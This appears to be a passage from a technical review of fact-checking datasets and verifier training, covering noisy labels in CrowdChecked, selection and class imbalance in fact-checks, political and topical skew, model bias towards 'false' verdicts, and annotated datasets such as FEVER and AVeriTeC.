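Researchers have studied wrong links more directly as a training problem than any other error. In *CrowdChecked*, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) trained a model to find the fact-check article that covers the claim in a tweet. The model does the linking on which distant supervision depends, but doesn't judge whether the tweet is true.

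People on social media often reply to a dubious post with a link to a fact-check. Hardalov and colleagues collected English-language replies and quote tweets that linked to Snopes between October 2017 and October 2021. They paired each linked article with the tweet the user had answered and with the tweet that began the conversation. After cleaning, they had 332,660 pairs covering 10,340 articles.

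Hardalov and colleagues estimated from hand-checked samples that only about 15 to 27 per cent of the pairs were correct, depending on the method. In the incorrect pairs, the person who posted the link might have been answering a claim elsewhere in the thread, or no claim in the thread at all.

#### Two ways to label the pairs

The team tried two automatic methods of selecting the good pairs:

- **Shared words:** Jaccard similarity is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both texts together. A program calculated it between the tweet and the article's title, and between the tweet and the subtitle, and took the average.
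- **A trained model:** the team trained Sentence-BERT, a model that turns texts into embeddings, on 999 hand-matched pairs from the CheckThat! competition of 2021. The score was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the tweet and the article's text.

Three annotators then judged 150 examples, 15 from each tenth of the Jaccard scale. The table gives the results for the tweets that users had answered directly. The last row combines six bands, each weighted by its size.

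| Jaccard similarity | Share of all pairs | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 62.6% | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 19.0% | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 10.2% | 47% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 4.2% | 76% |
| 0.4 or more | 4.0% | 92% |

Keeping only pairs above 0.3 leaves 27,387. By these estimates, about 84 per cent of them are correct, but the cut discards more than two thirds of the correct pairs in the full collection. These lost pairs mostly contain tweets that paraphrase the claim, the kind of example most needed to train a matching model. All these shares are rough because they come from samples of only 15.

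The cosine method has a similar weakness. Pairs that the trained model scored very highly added little, and Hardalov and colleagues suggest that these were already easy for the model.

#### Self-adaptive training

Some wrong pairs remain after the cut. To reduce their influence, the team adapted self-adaptive training, a method in which the model gradually revises the labels it is learning from. Each pair i has a label yᵢ that starts at 1, meaning a correct match. After an initial period of ordinary training, the program repeatedly updates it:

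yᵢ ← α × yᵢ + (1 − α) × ŷᵢ

Here ŷᵢ is the model's own current prediction, and α is 0.9, so each update keeps nine tenths of the old label.

The original method was for classification, where every example has a class label. Hardalov and colleagues had only pairs that were supposed to match, so they changed the loss. For a batch of m pairs, it is

loss = −(1/m) × Σ yᵢ² × log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the tweet's own article when choosing among all the articles in the batch. One factor of yᵢ is the revised label and the other is an extra weight, which together make doubtful pairs count for much less.

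Suppose a user linked to an article on ivermectin under a tweet about football, and the model's prediction for the pair stays at 0.1. The label falls from 1 to 0.91 after one update and to 0.41 after ten. The pair's weight in the loss is then 0.41², or 0.17. A good pair whose prediction stays at 0.9 would have a weight of 0.87 after ten updates.

#### The gain

Hardalov and colleagues tested their models on 202 tweets from CheckThat! 2021. Each tweet earns 1 point if the model ranks the right article first, half a point if second, and so on down to a fifth of a point for fifth place, with nothing for lower places. The table shows the average score, called MAP@5, as a percentage.

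| System | MAP@5 |
|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, 999 hand-matched pairs | 79.2 |
| Sentence-BERT, CrowdChecked pairs only | 80.8 |
| Sentence-BERT, both sets mixed | 82.3 |
| + harder batches and an adjustable loss | 82.6 |
| + revised labels | 83.6 |
| + extra weights | 84.3 |
| + word matching and re-ranking | 89.7 |
| + three models of each kind | 90.3 |
| Previous best system | 88.2 |

The full system beat the previous best by about two points. That is equivalent to moving the right article from outside the top five to first place for four of the 202 tweets. The revised labels and weights together added 1.7 points, but only 0.3 on the separate set of 199 tweets the team used during development. The largest gain, from 84.3 to 89.7, came from techniques that the previous best system had also used. The published results don't include the full system without self-adaptive training, so it isn't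 clear how much of the two-point gain came from tolerating label errors.

The evidence that the noisy data is useful is stronger. Training on about 27,000 noisy pairs worked slightly better than training on 999 clean ones, and using both worked better still. Training on the noisy pairs first and then the clean ones reached 83.1 without any special method for handling noise. This approach is simpler, so it is probably worth trying first if a small set of reliable labels is available.

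### Discarding examples on which models disagree

VeriTaS instead has several models score each claim and drops the claims whose scores are far apart. Hardalov and colleagues mention using predictions from several models as a possible next step for CrowdChecked, but nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same fact-checking data.

Discarding pairs is easy to understand and leaves a dataset that anyone can use with any training method. It also brings in outside opinions, whereas self-adaptive training relies on the model being trained. If that model wrongly classifies a difficult pair as a mismatch early on, the pair's weight falls and the model has less chance to learn from it.

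Discarding examples that seem mislabeled is permanent, and it can remove ambiguous claims, such as George Osborne's about household income, along with wrong labels. Self-adaptive training instead keeps a hard example at a lower weight, and can raise the weight again if the model changes its prediction.

Models can also disagree by chance. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same model was given identical requests for 293 claims on two occasions, its verdict changed for 20 of them. A filter that queries each model only once will therefore drop some good examples by chance. Querying each model several times would help but would take more compute.

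### Errors that all the labels share

None of these methods can repair an error that runs through all the labels. Suppose a program has converted every "half true" rating to "false". A model trained on those labels soon confidently predicts "false" for half-true claims. Because the prediction matches the label, self-adaptive training leaves the label unchanged. If the test labels were converted the same way, the test score won't reveal the problem either.

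Asking several models does not catch a journalist's mistake if they all read the same article and repeat it. Comparing fact-checks from different newsrooms is a better check, but most claims have only one fact-check. In the dataset of Altuncu and colleagues, 7,327 of 118,112 claims (6 per cent) overlap with a claim checked by another organisation. They also warn that a simple majority vote treats every organisation as equally careful and free of political bias.

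Newsrooms also don't always rate claims independently of each other. Snopes gave an "unproven" rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated the claim "false" and cited the Snopes article. PolitiFact went further than Snopes in this case, but a newsroom that repeated another's mistake would make the wrong label look better supported.

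Better linking would not remove every label error, because a tweet can match an article and still deserve a different verdict. CrowdChecked's word-matching program replaces every number with a zero, so a post stating that 122,000 people were sleeping rough and one giving the correct figure of 7,636 would look identical to it. Both posts belong with the same fact-check, but copying the verdict "false" to both would mislabel the second. Copying the verdict would also mislabel a post that quotes a false claim to deny it. Before copying a verdict, a program also has to check that the post makes the claim the journalist rated.

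#### Wrong label or wrong judgement?

When a verifier disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. In a study published in November 2026, Pavlíček and colleagues traced where a fact-checking system fails, but their results don't settle whether the verifier or the label is wrong. They used claims from AVeriTeC and two datasets of claims about Wikipedia content, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, and recorded whether the annotators' evidence reached the model that gave the verdict. In the easier of their two settings, the system made 62 errors on claims with annotators' evidence. The model had received all of that evidence in 56 of these cases, so a failed search couldn't explain the error.

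Pavlíček and colleagues count a verdict as an error when it differs from the reference label. In one case, the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* was a horror film was labelled as refuted because the evidence described it as a science-fiction film. The model answered "not enough information", which is at least defensible, since a film can belong to both genres. Pavlíček and colleagues call such cases a question of label policy and say that delivering all the annotated evidence doesn't prove that the label is right.

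They also gave the same evidence to ten models. For 26 of the 215 claims labeled "supported" or "refuted", at least seven models answered "not enough information". The labels might be wrong, the evidence might be insufficient, or the models might be making the same mistake. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish these explanations.

Looking for claims where the models agree with each other but not with the label is an easy way to find suspect labels, since people could re-examine 26 claims in a few days. But this method would miss every case where the models and the label are wrong together. To estimate how common those cases are, people would also have to independently check a random sample of the claims where the models and the label all agree.

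## How the choice of claims skews the data

Even if every label is correct, a verifier trained on fact-checks learns from an unrepresentative sample of claims, because journalists don't pick claims at random. They are unlikely to check a statement that Northfield's main library opens at nine, for example, whether or not it is true.

For *The truth game*, Cazzamatta (2025) interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles from eight countries to find out which claims fact-checkers consider worth checking. According to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), a claim must be checkable and spreading widely before fact-checkers take it on, and the newsroom must have the evidence and resources to check it. Fact-checkers also favour prominent and relevant claims.

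Some newsrooms choose claims more narrowly. Cazzamatta (2025), in *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators*, found that online rumours made up 90 to 100 per cent of fact-checks at the international news agencies studied, except the German agency dpa. The agencies looked for claims that were viral (particularly on Meta's platforms), timely and likely to affect society. This selection also affects VeriTaS, whose largest source is the news agency AFP.

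Most of what people say and language models write is unlike the claims that fact-checkers choose. A chatbot's answer about Northfield might contain 20 plain statements that nobody would dispute and one wrong date. Fact-check articles include hardly any plain statements for a verifier to train on.

### How few claims fact-checkers rate true

In October 2026, Wack and Warren published an analysis of FACTors, the dataset that Altuncu and colleagues built from 39 fact-checking organisations. The analysis covered the 115,952 claims with a verdict of true, partially true, false or misleading. Fact-checkers had rated 8 per cent of these true, or 11 per cent with "mostly true" included.

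| Fact-checks | Share rated true |
|---|---|
| All 39 organisations | 8% |
| Median of the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks | 1.1% |
| Wisconsin Watch | 73.7% |
| Published 2015–2018 | 13% |
| Published 2022–2024 | 5% |

The median organisation's share is far below the overall share, so a minority of organisations must supply most of the true verdicts. The one outlier is Wisconsin Watch, whose journalists answer readers' questions with a yes or a no, usually yes. The low share elsewhere therefore comes from how newsrooms choose claims, not from fact-checking itself.

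New organisations explain only part of the fall over time, because the share also fell to 7 per cent among those already active by 2018. A likely reason is that fact-checkers have moved from politicians' statements towards online rumours, which are more often false. PolitiFact's figures fit this explanation. It gave one of its top two ratings to 27.5 per cent of claims from 2008 to 2023, but to 11 per cent in the articles that Lee and colleagues collected from 2016 to 2022.

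The 8 per cent figure is uncertain, because a language model assigned more than a third of the ratings in FACTors and made some mistakes. Wack and Warren got 7.6 per cent when they kept only original verdicts that always map to the same rating. That recount excludes verdicts with ambiguous wording, but it could still include the model's mistakes.

Other collections are even more lopsided. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) reports that 90 per cent of its ClaimReview claims were false. Before the VeriTaS team added corrected claims to its dataset, intact claims were far rarer still, probably because the team kept mainly social media posts and counted a claim as intact only if it passed on every property.

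#### What people ask about

Wack and Warren compared these verdicts with posts that ordinary users had questioned. People on X often reply to a post by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether the post is true. In a sample of such requests from January and February 2026, Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4 per cent of them true.

Grok makes mistakes, so this share is only an estimate. In a sample, a Perplexity model agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. Treating Perplexity's answers as correct gave almost the same share of true posts, 50.2 per cent. Somebody had doubted each of these posts, so the share of true claims in everyday writing is probably higher.

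### Correcting for the share of false claims

A verifier trained mostly on false claims learns to expect them. If it gives probabilities, there is a simple correction. Let p be the probability it gives that a claim is false, π the share of false claims in its training data, and π′ the share where people will use it. The corrected probability is

p′ = p(π′/π) / [p(π′/π) + (1 − p)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

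Suppose a researcher trains a verifier on FACTors and counts every verdict other than "true" as false, so that 92 per cent of the claims are false. The verifier is well calibrated on such data, meaning that 80 of every 100 claims to which it gives an 80 per cent chance of being false really are false. It gives this probability to a new claim in a setting where half of all claims are false:

p′ = 0.8(0.5/0.92) / [0.8(0.5/0.92) + 0.2(0.5/0.08)] = 0.435 / (0.435 + 1.25) = 0.26

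The corrected probability that the claim is false is only 26 per cent. The uncorrected figure of 80 per cent was below the 92 per cent average in the training data, so something about the claim had made it look more likely to be true than usual. In the new setting, the verifier should label a claim false only if the uncorrected probability is above 92 per cent.

The corrected chance depends heavily on π′, the share of claims in the new setting that are false. If that share were 70 per cent, the corrected chance would be 45 per cent, and if it were 20 per cent, the chance would be 8 per cent. Someone therefore has to estimate the share, but checking just 200 randomly chosen claims by hand would usually give it to within about 7 percentage points.

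The formula assumes that the training data and the new setting differ only in their shares of true and false claims, and that the claims within each class are otherwise similar. That is doubtful here, because a true claim usually gets a fact-check only if it sounds wrong. A verifier trained on surprising true claims has learned little about ordinary ones, so its probabilities for them may be poor in ways the formula can't fix.

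### Political selection

Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, looked for a political pattern in 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between January 2008 and July 2023. They counted "half true" and "mixture" ratings as false, which put 72.5 per cent of the statements in that category. A program then searched for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians and found at least one name in 26.6 per cent of the statements.

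False statements had 88.1 per cent higher odds than true ones of mentioning mainly Democrats, and 26.5 per cent lower odds of mentioning mainly Republicans. These figures are adjusted for the statement's length, the year, the fact-checker and the time until the next election.

These figures strictly describe statements checked at election time, because the statistical model lets the gap change with the number of months to the next election. At the average distance of 11.6 months, the published coefficients imply odds about 80 per cent higher for Democrats and only 9 per cent lower for Republicans, so the pattern for Democrats is much more stable.

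The study measured who appears in a statement, not who made it. One false statement attacked Democrats by claiming that John Podesta, a Democrat, had rigged the polls. Chuai and colleagues conclude that the false statements tended to favour Republicans. PolitiFact also records who made each statement. Of the 13,693 statements the team could trace to politicians, 8,053 (59 per cent) came from Republicans.

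#### Why unequal selection doesn't show biased verdicts

Fact-checkers might scrutinise one side more closely, or one side might spread more falsehoods that go viral. Chuai and colleagues say that separating these explanations would probably require a representative sample of all the misinformation in circulation, which nobody has.

Neither explanation implies that the verdicts are wrong. Suppose two parties each make 100 false statements, and fact-checkers examine 60 from the first party and 30 from the second. If they correctly rate all 90 false, the first party gets twice as many "false" verdicts even though no verdict is biased. To find out whether verdicts are biased, people would have to rate the same statements again without knowing who made them or whom they helped.

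A verifier can learn a political shortcut even from correct verdicts. If false statements in the training data name Democrats more often than true ones do, the verifier may learn to use a Democrat's name as a sign that a statement is false. It would then be too likely to label true statements about Democrats false. Researchers could test for this by swapping the politicians' names in both the claim and the evidence and checking whether the verdict changes.

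### Topic, language and region

The share of true statements also varies greatly by topic. The table uses counts from Chuai and colleagues for some of the most common topic tags on PolitiFact and Snopes.

| Topic tag | Statements | Rated true or mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1,829 | 38% |
| Education | 1,306 | 35% |
| Immigration | 1,222 | 23% |
| Public health | 1,179 | 19% |
| Coronavirus | 1,490 | 10% |
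| Facebook fact-checks | 4,335 | 8% |
| Junk news | 1,415 | 0.2% |

Chuai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the mix of topics doesn't depend on whether statements are true. They base this partly on a test that compares each topic's share of the true statements with its share of the false ones. But both sets of shares add up to roughly the same total, so the average difference must be close to zero. The counts are more informative. A verifier trained on these statements could learn that claims about the coronavirus are nearly always false.

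Topic was a much weaker predictor of the verdict among the posts that X users questioned. Across Wack and Warren's ten named topics, the share of posts that Grok rated true ranged only from 49.4 per cent for religion and identity to 58.3 per cent for science and climate. For health and medicine it was 49.6 per cent.

English dominates the data. FACTors is entirely in English, and even VeriTaS, which covers 54 languages, is 39.0 per cent English, 10.9 per cent Spanish and 5.8 per cent Hindi. Seventeen of its languages have fewer than 50 claims each, too few to train or test a verifier on each language separately. The language of a claim affects some models' accuracy more than others'. When Rothermel and colleagues tested models with web search on the newest VeriTaS claims, GPT-5.2's average error was 0.261 in English and 0.393 in other languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same error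 in both (0.172 and 0.188).

*M4FC* (Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych, 2025) tried to widen the coverage with 6,980 claims about images, in ten languages. The images come from 159 countries, most often in Asia, Africa and Europe, but fact-checkers in only 17 countries chose them. Geng and colleagues recommend only the English part, with its natural imbalance, for training, and reserve the multilingual versions for testing because of linguistic biases. If nearly all the Tamil claims in a training set were false, for instance, a verifier could learn to label every Tamil claim false.

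### Do models lean towards "false"?

Rothermel and colleagues report that many models are strongly biased towards rating VeriTaS claims as compromised. The benchmark is well suited to detecting this bias because half of its claims are intact. The table shows the average squared error on claims from the first quarter of 2026. On this scale, answering "not enough information" gives an error of about 1, and reversing the verdict gives an error of about 4.

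| Model | Intact, no search | Compromised, no search | Intact, with search | Compromised, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.210 | 0.049 | 0.643 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.179 | 0.240 | 0.544 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.097 | 0.167 | 0.371 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.059 | 0.290 | 0.277 | 0.438 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.572 | 0.337 | 0.161 | 0.202 |

Without search, all eight general-purpose models had larger errors on intact claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error of 1.210 is what a model would get if it reversed the verdict on about 30 per cent of the intact claims and was perfect on the rest. With search, six models still did worse on intact claims, but Gemma 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the figures don't show how the best current models behave, but the pattern is worth testing for.

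Fact-checks in the training data are one possible explanation for the results, since models have probably read thousands of articles that debunk claims of this kind. Rothermel and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and several others also fit.

The most convincing explanation for the models' lean toward judging claims false is that the claims were newer than their training data, and a true report of an unfamiliar event can easily look invented. Search reduced Gemini 3 Flash's error on intact claims from 1.097 to 0.371 but left its error on compromised claims almost unchanged. If the lean were mainly learned from fact-checks, search should have helped less. Some of the remaining lean could come from missing evidence, because the test allowed only pages published before the claim.

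The scoring probably also contributes, since an intact claim fails if the model makes even one mistaken objection. If a model correctly passed an intact claim on each of three properties 90 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would pass the claim on all three only 73 per cent of the time.

The generated claims can't be the whole cause. In the team's test for stylistic shortcuts, GPT-5.2 had a larger error on original intact claims (0.577) than on compromised ones (0.189), so it leaned towards "false" even without corrected claims. Gemini 3 Pro leaned slightly the other way, with an error of 0.264 on intact claims and 0.349 on compromised ones.

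Models may also have general habits that look like distrust. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" whatever "no" implied. This could affect a verifier asked "Is this claim true?", but it applies less clearly to VeriTaS, which uses scores. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), Llama 3.1 refused to write passages supporting some potentially harmful claims but wrote passages against them. The effect on verdicts seems small, since instructing the system to favour claims shifted its final labels by only 4 per cent.

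Some models seem to avoid the top rating on a scale even when they don't classify the claim as false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which accuracy was only 10 per cent on claims that PolitiFact had rated "true" but 47 per cent on those it had rated "mostly true".

Models do not always lean towards "false". *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that GPT and GLM models judged true claims more accurately than false ones when checking news written by AI. The paper's explanation is that true claims are more likely to appear in the models' training data. Researchers could isolate the effect of fact-checks by training copies of one model on sets with different shares of false claims, then testing all the copies on the same balanced set.

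### Remedies and the cues they leave

Reweighting makes each example from the rarer class count for more during training. If 92 per cent of the claims are false, giving each true claim a weight of 11.5 makes the two classes count equally. This has the same purpose as the formula above and relies on the same assumption. It also magnifies labelling mistakes, because a false claim mislabelled "true" gets the weight of 11.5 too.

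Researchers can instead discard false claims until the classes are equal. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* did this, then selected 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013. If 90 per cent of a set of 1,000 claims are false, balancing it leaves only 200. The true claims are still the unusual ones that fact-checkers chose, so neither discarding nor reweighting teaches a verifier about ordinary true statements.

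#### True claims from elsewhere

Many datasets of claims about images take their true examples from photographs and captions published by reputable news outlets. Geng and colleagues point out that these can differ too much from real misinformation in content, image resolution and writing style. A verifier may learn to distinguish news captions from Facebook posts, and would then trust false claims written in the style of a news agency.

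Posts that users have questioned would be a closer match, because the true and false ones come from the same platform and people doubted both. Community Notes could supply some labels. Contributors had classified the post as "not misleading" in about 614,000 (19.6 per cent) of the 3.1 million notes released by October 2026. X doesn't display such notes under posts or give them its "Helpful" status, so these labels would be less reliable than a journalist's verdict. But people could check a sample, and even a few thousand reliable labels would add true claims of a kind that fact-checkers rarely publish.

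The best source would be more fact-checks like Wisconsin Watch's, where true and false claims both come from readers' questions and get the same kind of article. Those fact-checks are few and cover one American state.

#### Generated true claims

Generating corrected claims, as the VeriTaS team did, keeps the topic, and often the image, the same across the two classes, so it removes some of the cues that news captions leave. For M4FC, GPT-4o wrote true claims by combining the date, place, people and event that a fact-checker had identified for an image. These claims are likely to be full of names and dates, so a verifier could learn to label claims true because they are detailed. Geng and colleagues recommend using the versions with these generated claims only for testing.

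VeriTaS is partly protected because language models also reworded the false claims, so both classes have machine-written wording. However, only the corrected claims started from an explanation of what was wrong, and Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are still wordy or unnatural.

Before training on such data, researchers can check for these cues by training a small classifier to separate original from corrected claims using only the text of the claims. If it did much better than chance, a verifier could use the same cues. Researchers could then have the model that wrote the corrected claims also write false ones with the same level of detail, such as "Northfield opened ten public libraries in 2024 but closed four" when it had closed fourteen. The verifier could then no longer infer the verdict from the style and would have to check the number.

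## Comparison with datasets labelled by annotators

Researchers who don't want to rely on journalists' verdicts can pay annotators to label examples. Some projects have annotators write the claims as well. Others start from published fact-checks and pay annotators to add what the articles lack, mainly evidence in a form a model can use.

### Claims that annotators wrote: FEVER

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built a dataset of 185,445 claims without using any fact-checks. A team of 50 annotators worked in two stages:

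1. **Writing.** An annotator got a random sentence from the introduction to a popular Wikipedia page and wrote claims that each stated one fact. The annotator then altered these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, making them more general or more specific, or swapping in a similar or dissimilar person, thing or relation.
2. **Labelling.** An annotator who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, the annotator also selected the sentences that justified the choice.

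A FEVER label depends only on what the selected Wikipedia sentences establish. For example, Wikipedia describes Shakira as a Colombian singer, but the FEVER team advised annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info" rather than refuted, because she could hold both nationalities. A fact-checker's "half true", by contrast, may rest on an interview or on one of several readings of the claim.

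The team checked 227 examples and found 91.2 per cent of them correct. Only four had the wrong label, and most of the other faulty examples had too little evidence.

FEVER also has many of the plain statements that fact-checkers ignore, such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor." In its training set, 55 per cent of the claims are supported and 20 per cent are refuted, almost the reverse of a typical collection of fact-checks. But most of these claims don't need automated checking, and annotators can also introduce cues to the label when they write claims. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so Thorne and colleagues redesigned the interface to discourage this. A verifier could otherwise learn to associate "not" with "refuted".

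### Annotated evidence for published fact-checks

#### The Snopes corpus

In *A Richly Annotated Corpus for Different Tasks in Automated Fact-Checking* (2019), Hanselowski, Stab and colleagues took 6,422 claims from Snopes and kept the journalists' verdicts. Glockner and colleagues call this dataset UKP-Snopes. Snopes marks the passages it quotes from its sources, which gave the team 16,509 snippets of evidence. At least six crowdworkers judged whether each snippet supported the claim, refuted it or had no stance towards it. For snippets with a stance, crowdworkers then picked out the sentences that mattered, on average 2.3 of the 6.5 sentences in a snippet.

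Glockner and colleagues noted that 45.5 per cent of the snippets had no stance and most of the rest supported the claim. False claims had so much support partly because 30 per cent of the linked documents were false news or satire, and many of the quoted passages came from such sites.

Hanselowski and colleagues tested how well the evidence predicted the verdict by correlating each claim's verdict with the number of supporting snippets minus the number of refuting ones. The correlation was only 0.16. A program that paired each verdict with the journalist's quotations would therefore create many records in which the evidence contradicts the verdict, and no one could detect this from the published fields.

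The annotation revealed this problem but did not solve it, because the verdicts still came from Snopes. The best model reached a macro-F1 of 48.5 per cent when given the sentences crowdworkers had selected, compared with up to about 70 per cent for systems on FEVER.

#### AVeriTeC

For AVeriTeC, annotators replaced the verdicts too. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVERITEC*, started from 8,000 fact-check articles and ended with 4,568 claims from 50 organisations. The work went as follows:

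1. One annotator read the article and rewrote each main claim so that it made sense on its own. "We have 21 million unemployed", for example, needs a country and a date. The team then dropped predictions, opinions and claims that depended on images or video.
2. A second annotator turned the journalist's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages. The fact-check itself was off limits as a source, and the search tool offered only pages dated before the claim. This annotator also gave a provisional verdict.
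3. A third annotator, who didn't see the article, read the questions and answers, gave a verdict and wrote a short justification.
4. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated steps 2 and 3. If they differed again, the team discarded the claim.

For the claim about 122,000 rough sleepers, the second annotator might ask how many people were homeless on census night and how many of those were sleeping rough. The third annotator can see from both answers that the claim is wrong. If they had only the first answer, 122,494, they might well choose "supported", and the claim would go back for better evidence because of the mismatch.

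About 27 per cent of the published claims went through steps 2 and 3 a second time, even though the second annotator had a finished fact-check to work from. Mined evidence is not tested in this way. In a comparison by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, none of 12 earlier datasets of real claims had evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. They count PUBHEALTH's evidence as free of leaks, which is doubtful because its main evidence text is the fact-check article.

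The blind check can miss errors because the third annotator sees only the evidence that the second one chose. If the journalist overlooked an important source, the second annotator probably did too, and the two annotators' verdicts would still match.

The date limit was also imperfect. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, and Google sometimes gave the wrong date for a page. The team estimated that about 6 per cent of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

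AVeriTeC also has the skewed selection of claims described in the previous section. It includes every claim from its period that fact-checkers had rated true, but 57 per cent of the training claims are refuted and only 28 per cent are supported.

A more recent criticism is that annotated evidence is too tidy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that FEVER, AVeriTeC and SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, all provide clean and complete evidence. A verifier could do well on them and still fail when its search returns incomplete, incorrect or contradictory evidence.

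### Comparing the agreement figures

| Dataset | Claims | Who gave the verdict | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 185,445 | annotators | kappa 0.68 on verdicts |
| Snopes corpus | 6,422 | journalists | kappa 0.70 on stance, 0.55 on sentences |
| AVeriTeC | 4,568 | annotators | kappa 0.62 on verdicts |
| VeriTaS | 25,000 | models that read the article | 97.5% match between models and people |

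These figures measure different things. The Snopes corpus has no agreement figure for its verdicts because each claim received only one. Its agreement of 0.70 for stance is between the pooled answers of two groups of crowdworkers, and pooling evens out individual mistakes.

Even FEVER's and AVeriTeC's figures for verdicts come from different versions of kappa. The general formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

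For AVeriTeC, a second set of annotators gathered new evidence for 100 claims and gave new verdicts. Their agreement with the first set was 0.62 on a version of kappa that assumes chance agreement of 0.25, because there are four labels. This means the two sets agreed on about 71 of the 100 claims. Fleiss' kappa, which allows for most claims being refuted, was only 0.50. That is the fairer figure to compare with FEVER's 0.68, which is also a Fleiss' kappa and implies that two FEVER annotators agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Real claims are harder to label consistently, even for people who have a fact-check in front of them.

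That limits what AVeriTeC can show about good verifiers. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists the HerO system at 75.2 per cent accuracy on the development set, where always answering "refuted" would score 61.0. GPT-5.4 with web search later reached 77.0 per cent in the OpenFC tests. Models thus match the labels slightly more often than a second set of annotators did. The published labels are probably more reliable than one annotator's opinion, because they passed the blind check, but a difference of two or three points between good verifiers may be due more to the labels than to the verifiers.

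The 97.5 per cent for VeriTaS isn't comparable with these figures, because it measures only whether models and people read the same fact-check in the same way.

Annotators agreed even less on the evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the questions and answers from the two rounds using METEOR, a measure of similar wording on which identical texts score about 1, and the average was 0.22. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the average number of litres per person, and both approaches could be valid. ProFact's rewards for matching the annotators' questions can likewise be low for a valid question that the annotators didn't ask.

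### What the labels cost

AVeriTeC paid crowdworkers €40,835, or about €9 per published claim. VeriTaS spent about 66 cents per claim on model fees and used 2,900 GPU hours in total. If a GPU hour costs $3, the computing adds about 35 cents per claim, which brings the cost to about a dollar per claim.

A researcher who needs only "true" and "false" labels could probably build a dataset like VeriTaS even more cheaply, by using one scoring model instead of four. Before the team removed the claims on which the models disagreed, the four together matched human judgements on 97.6 per cent of 207 claims, and each model alone matched them on between 95.7 and 97.1 per cent. The gap was larger on the finer measure of squared error, so the extra models did improve the scores.

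Neither total includes the researchers' time or the journalists' work, and 12 of the people who validated VeriTaS were unpaid. More importantly, the two teams paid for different kinds of record. An AVeriTeC record has on average 2.6 questions, nearly all with an answer and a source, and a verdict from someone who had not read the fact-check. A VeriTaS record has detailed scores and a short justification, but no separate evidence for a verifier to use.

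The better buy depends on the verifier. One that runs its own searches and is rewarded for the right verdict needs only the claim, its date and a label, so paying €9 for evidence would be wasteful unless the training also rewards the steps leading to the verdict. A classifier that takes a fixed text as input needs evidence. Downloading the pages that journalists cited is cheap, but in the Snopes corpus such material often fails to support the verdict.

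The price also reflects how hard the claims are. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to spend no more than two or three minutes labelling a FEVER claim. Even at that pace, labelling the whole dataset once would take 6,200 to 9,300 hours. Producing the same number of AVeriTeC records at €9 each would cost about €1.7 million.

Annotated evidence is especially useful for finding out where a verifier goes wrong. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine models on AVeriTeC, SciFact and two datasets of climate claims. Replacing the evidence the systems had found with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, so the systems' main weakness was finding evidence rather than judging it. Nobody could have measured this from claims and verdicts alone. This kind of test needs only a few hundred annotated records,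 so it costs much less than annotating a training set.

### Which claims train better verifiers?

The most direct evidence on training comes from before most researchers had switched to large language models. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, trained the classifier RoBERTa-large on one dataset at a time and tested it on the others. They called claims "artificial" if crowdworkers had written them for a dataset and "natural" if they came from elsewhere. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent for some of the datasets, using sentence-level evidence. Scores in brackets are for models tested on the dataset they were trained on.

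| Training data | Examples | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PUBHEALTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (artificial) | 145,327 | 48.7 | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| VitaminC (artificial) | 370,653 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 22.0 |
| PUBHEALTH (natural) | 8,370 | 24.2 | 42.0 | (72.1) |
| Climate-FEVER (natural) | 6,140 | (62.5) | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| SciFact (natural) | 868 | 32.5 | (54.3) | 4.5 |

Pan and colleagues found that models trained on artificial claims transferred better to natural claims than models trained on other natural claims did. Across all the pairs they tested, macro-F1 was on average 36.9 per cent lower than with training on the target dataset when models moved from artificial to natural claims, and 56 per cent lower when they moved between natural datasets. On SciFact, the model trained on FEVER beat the one trained on SciFact itself.

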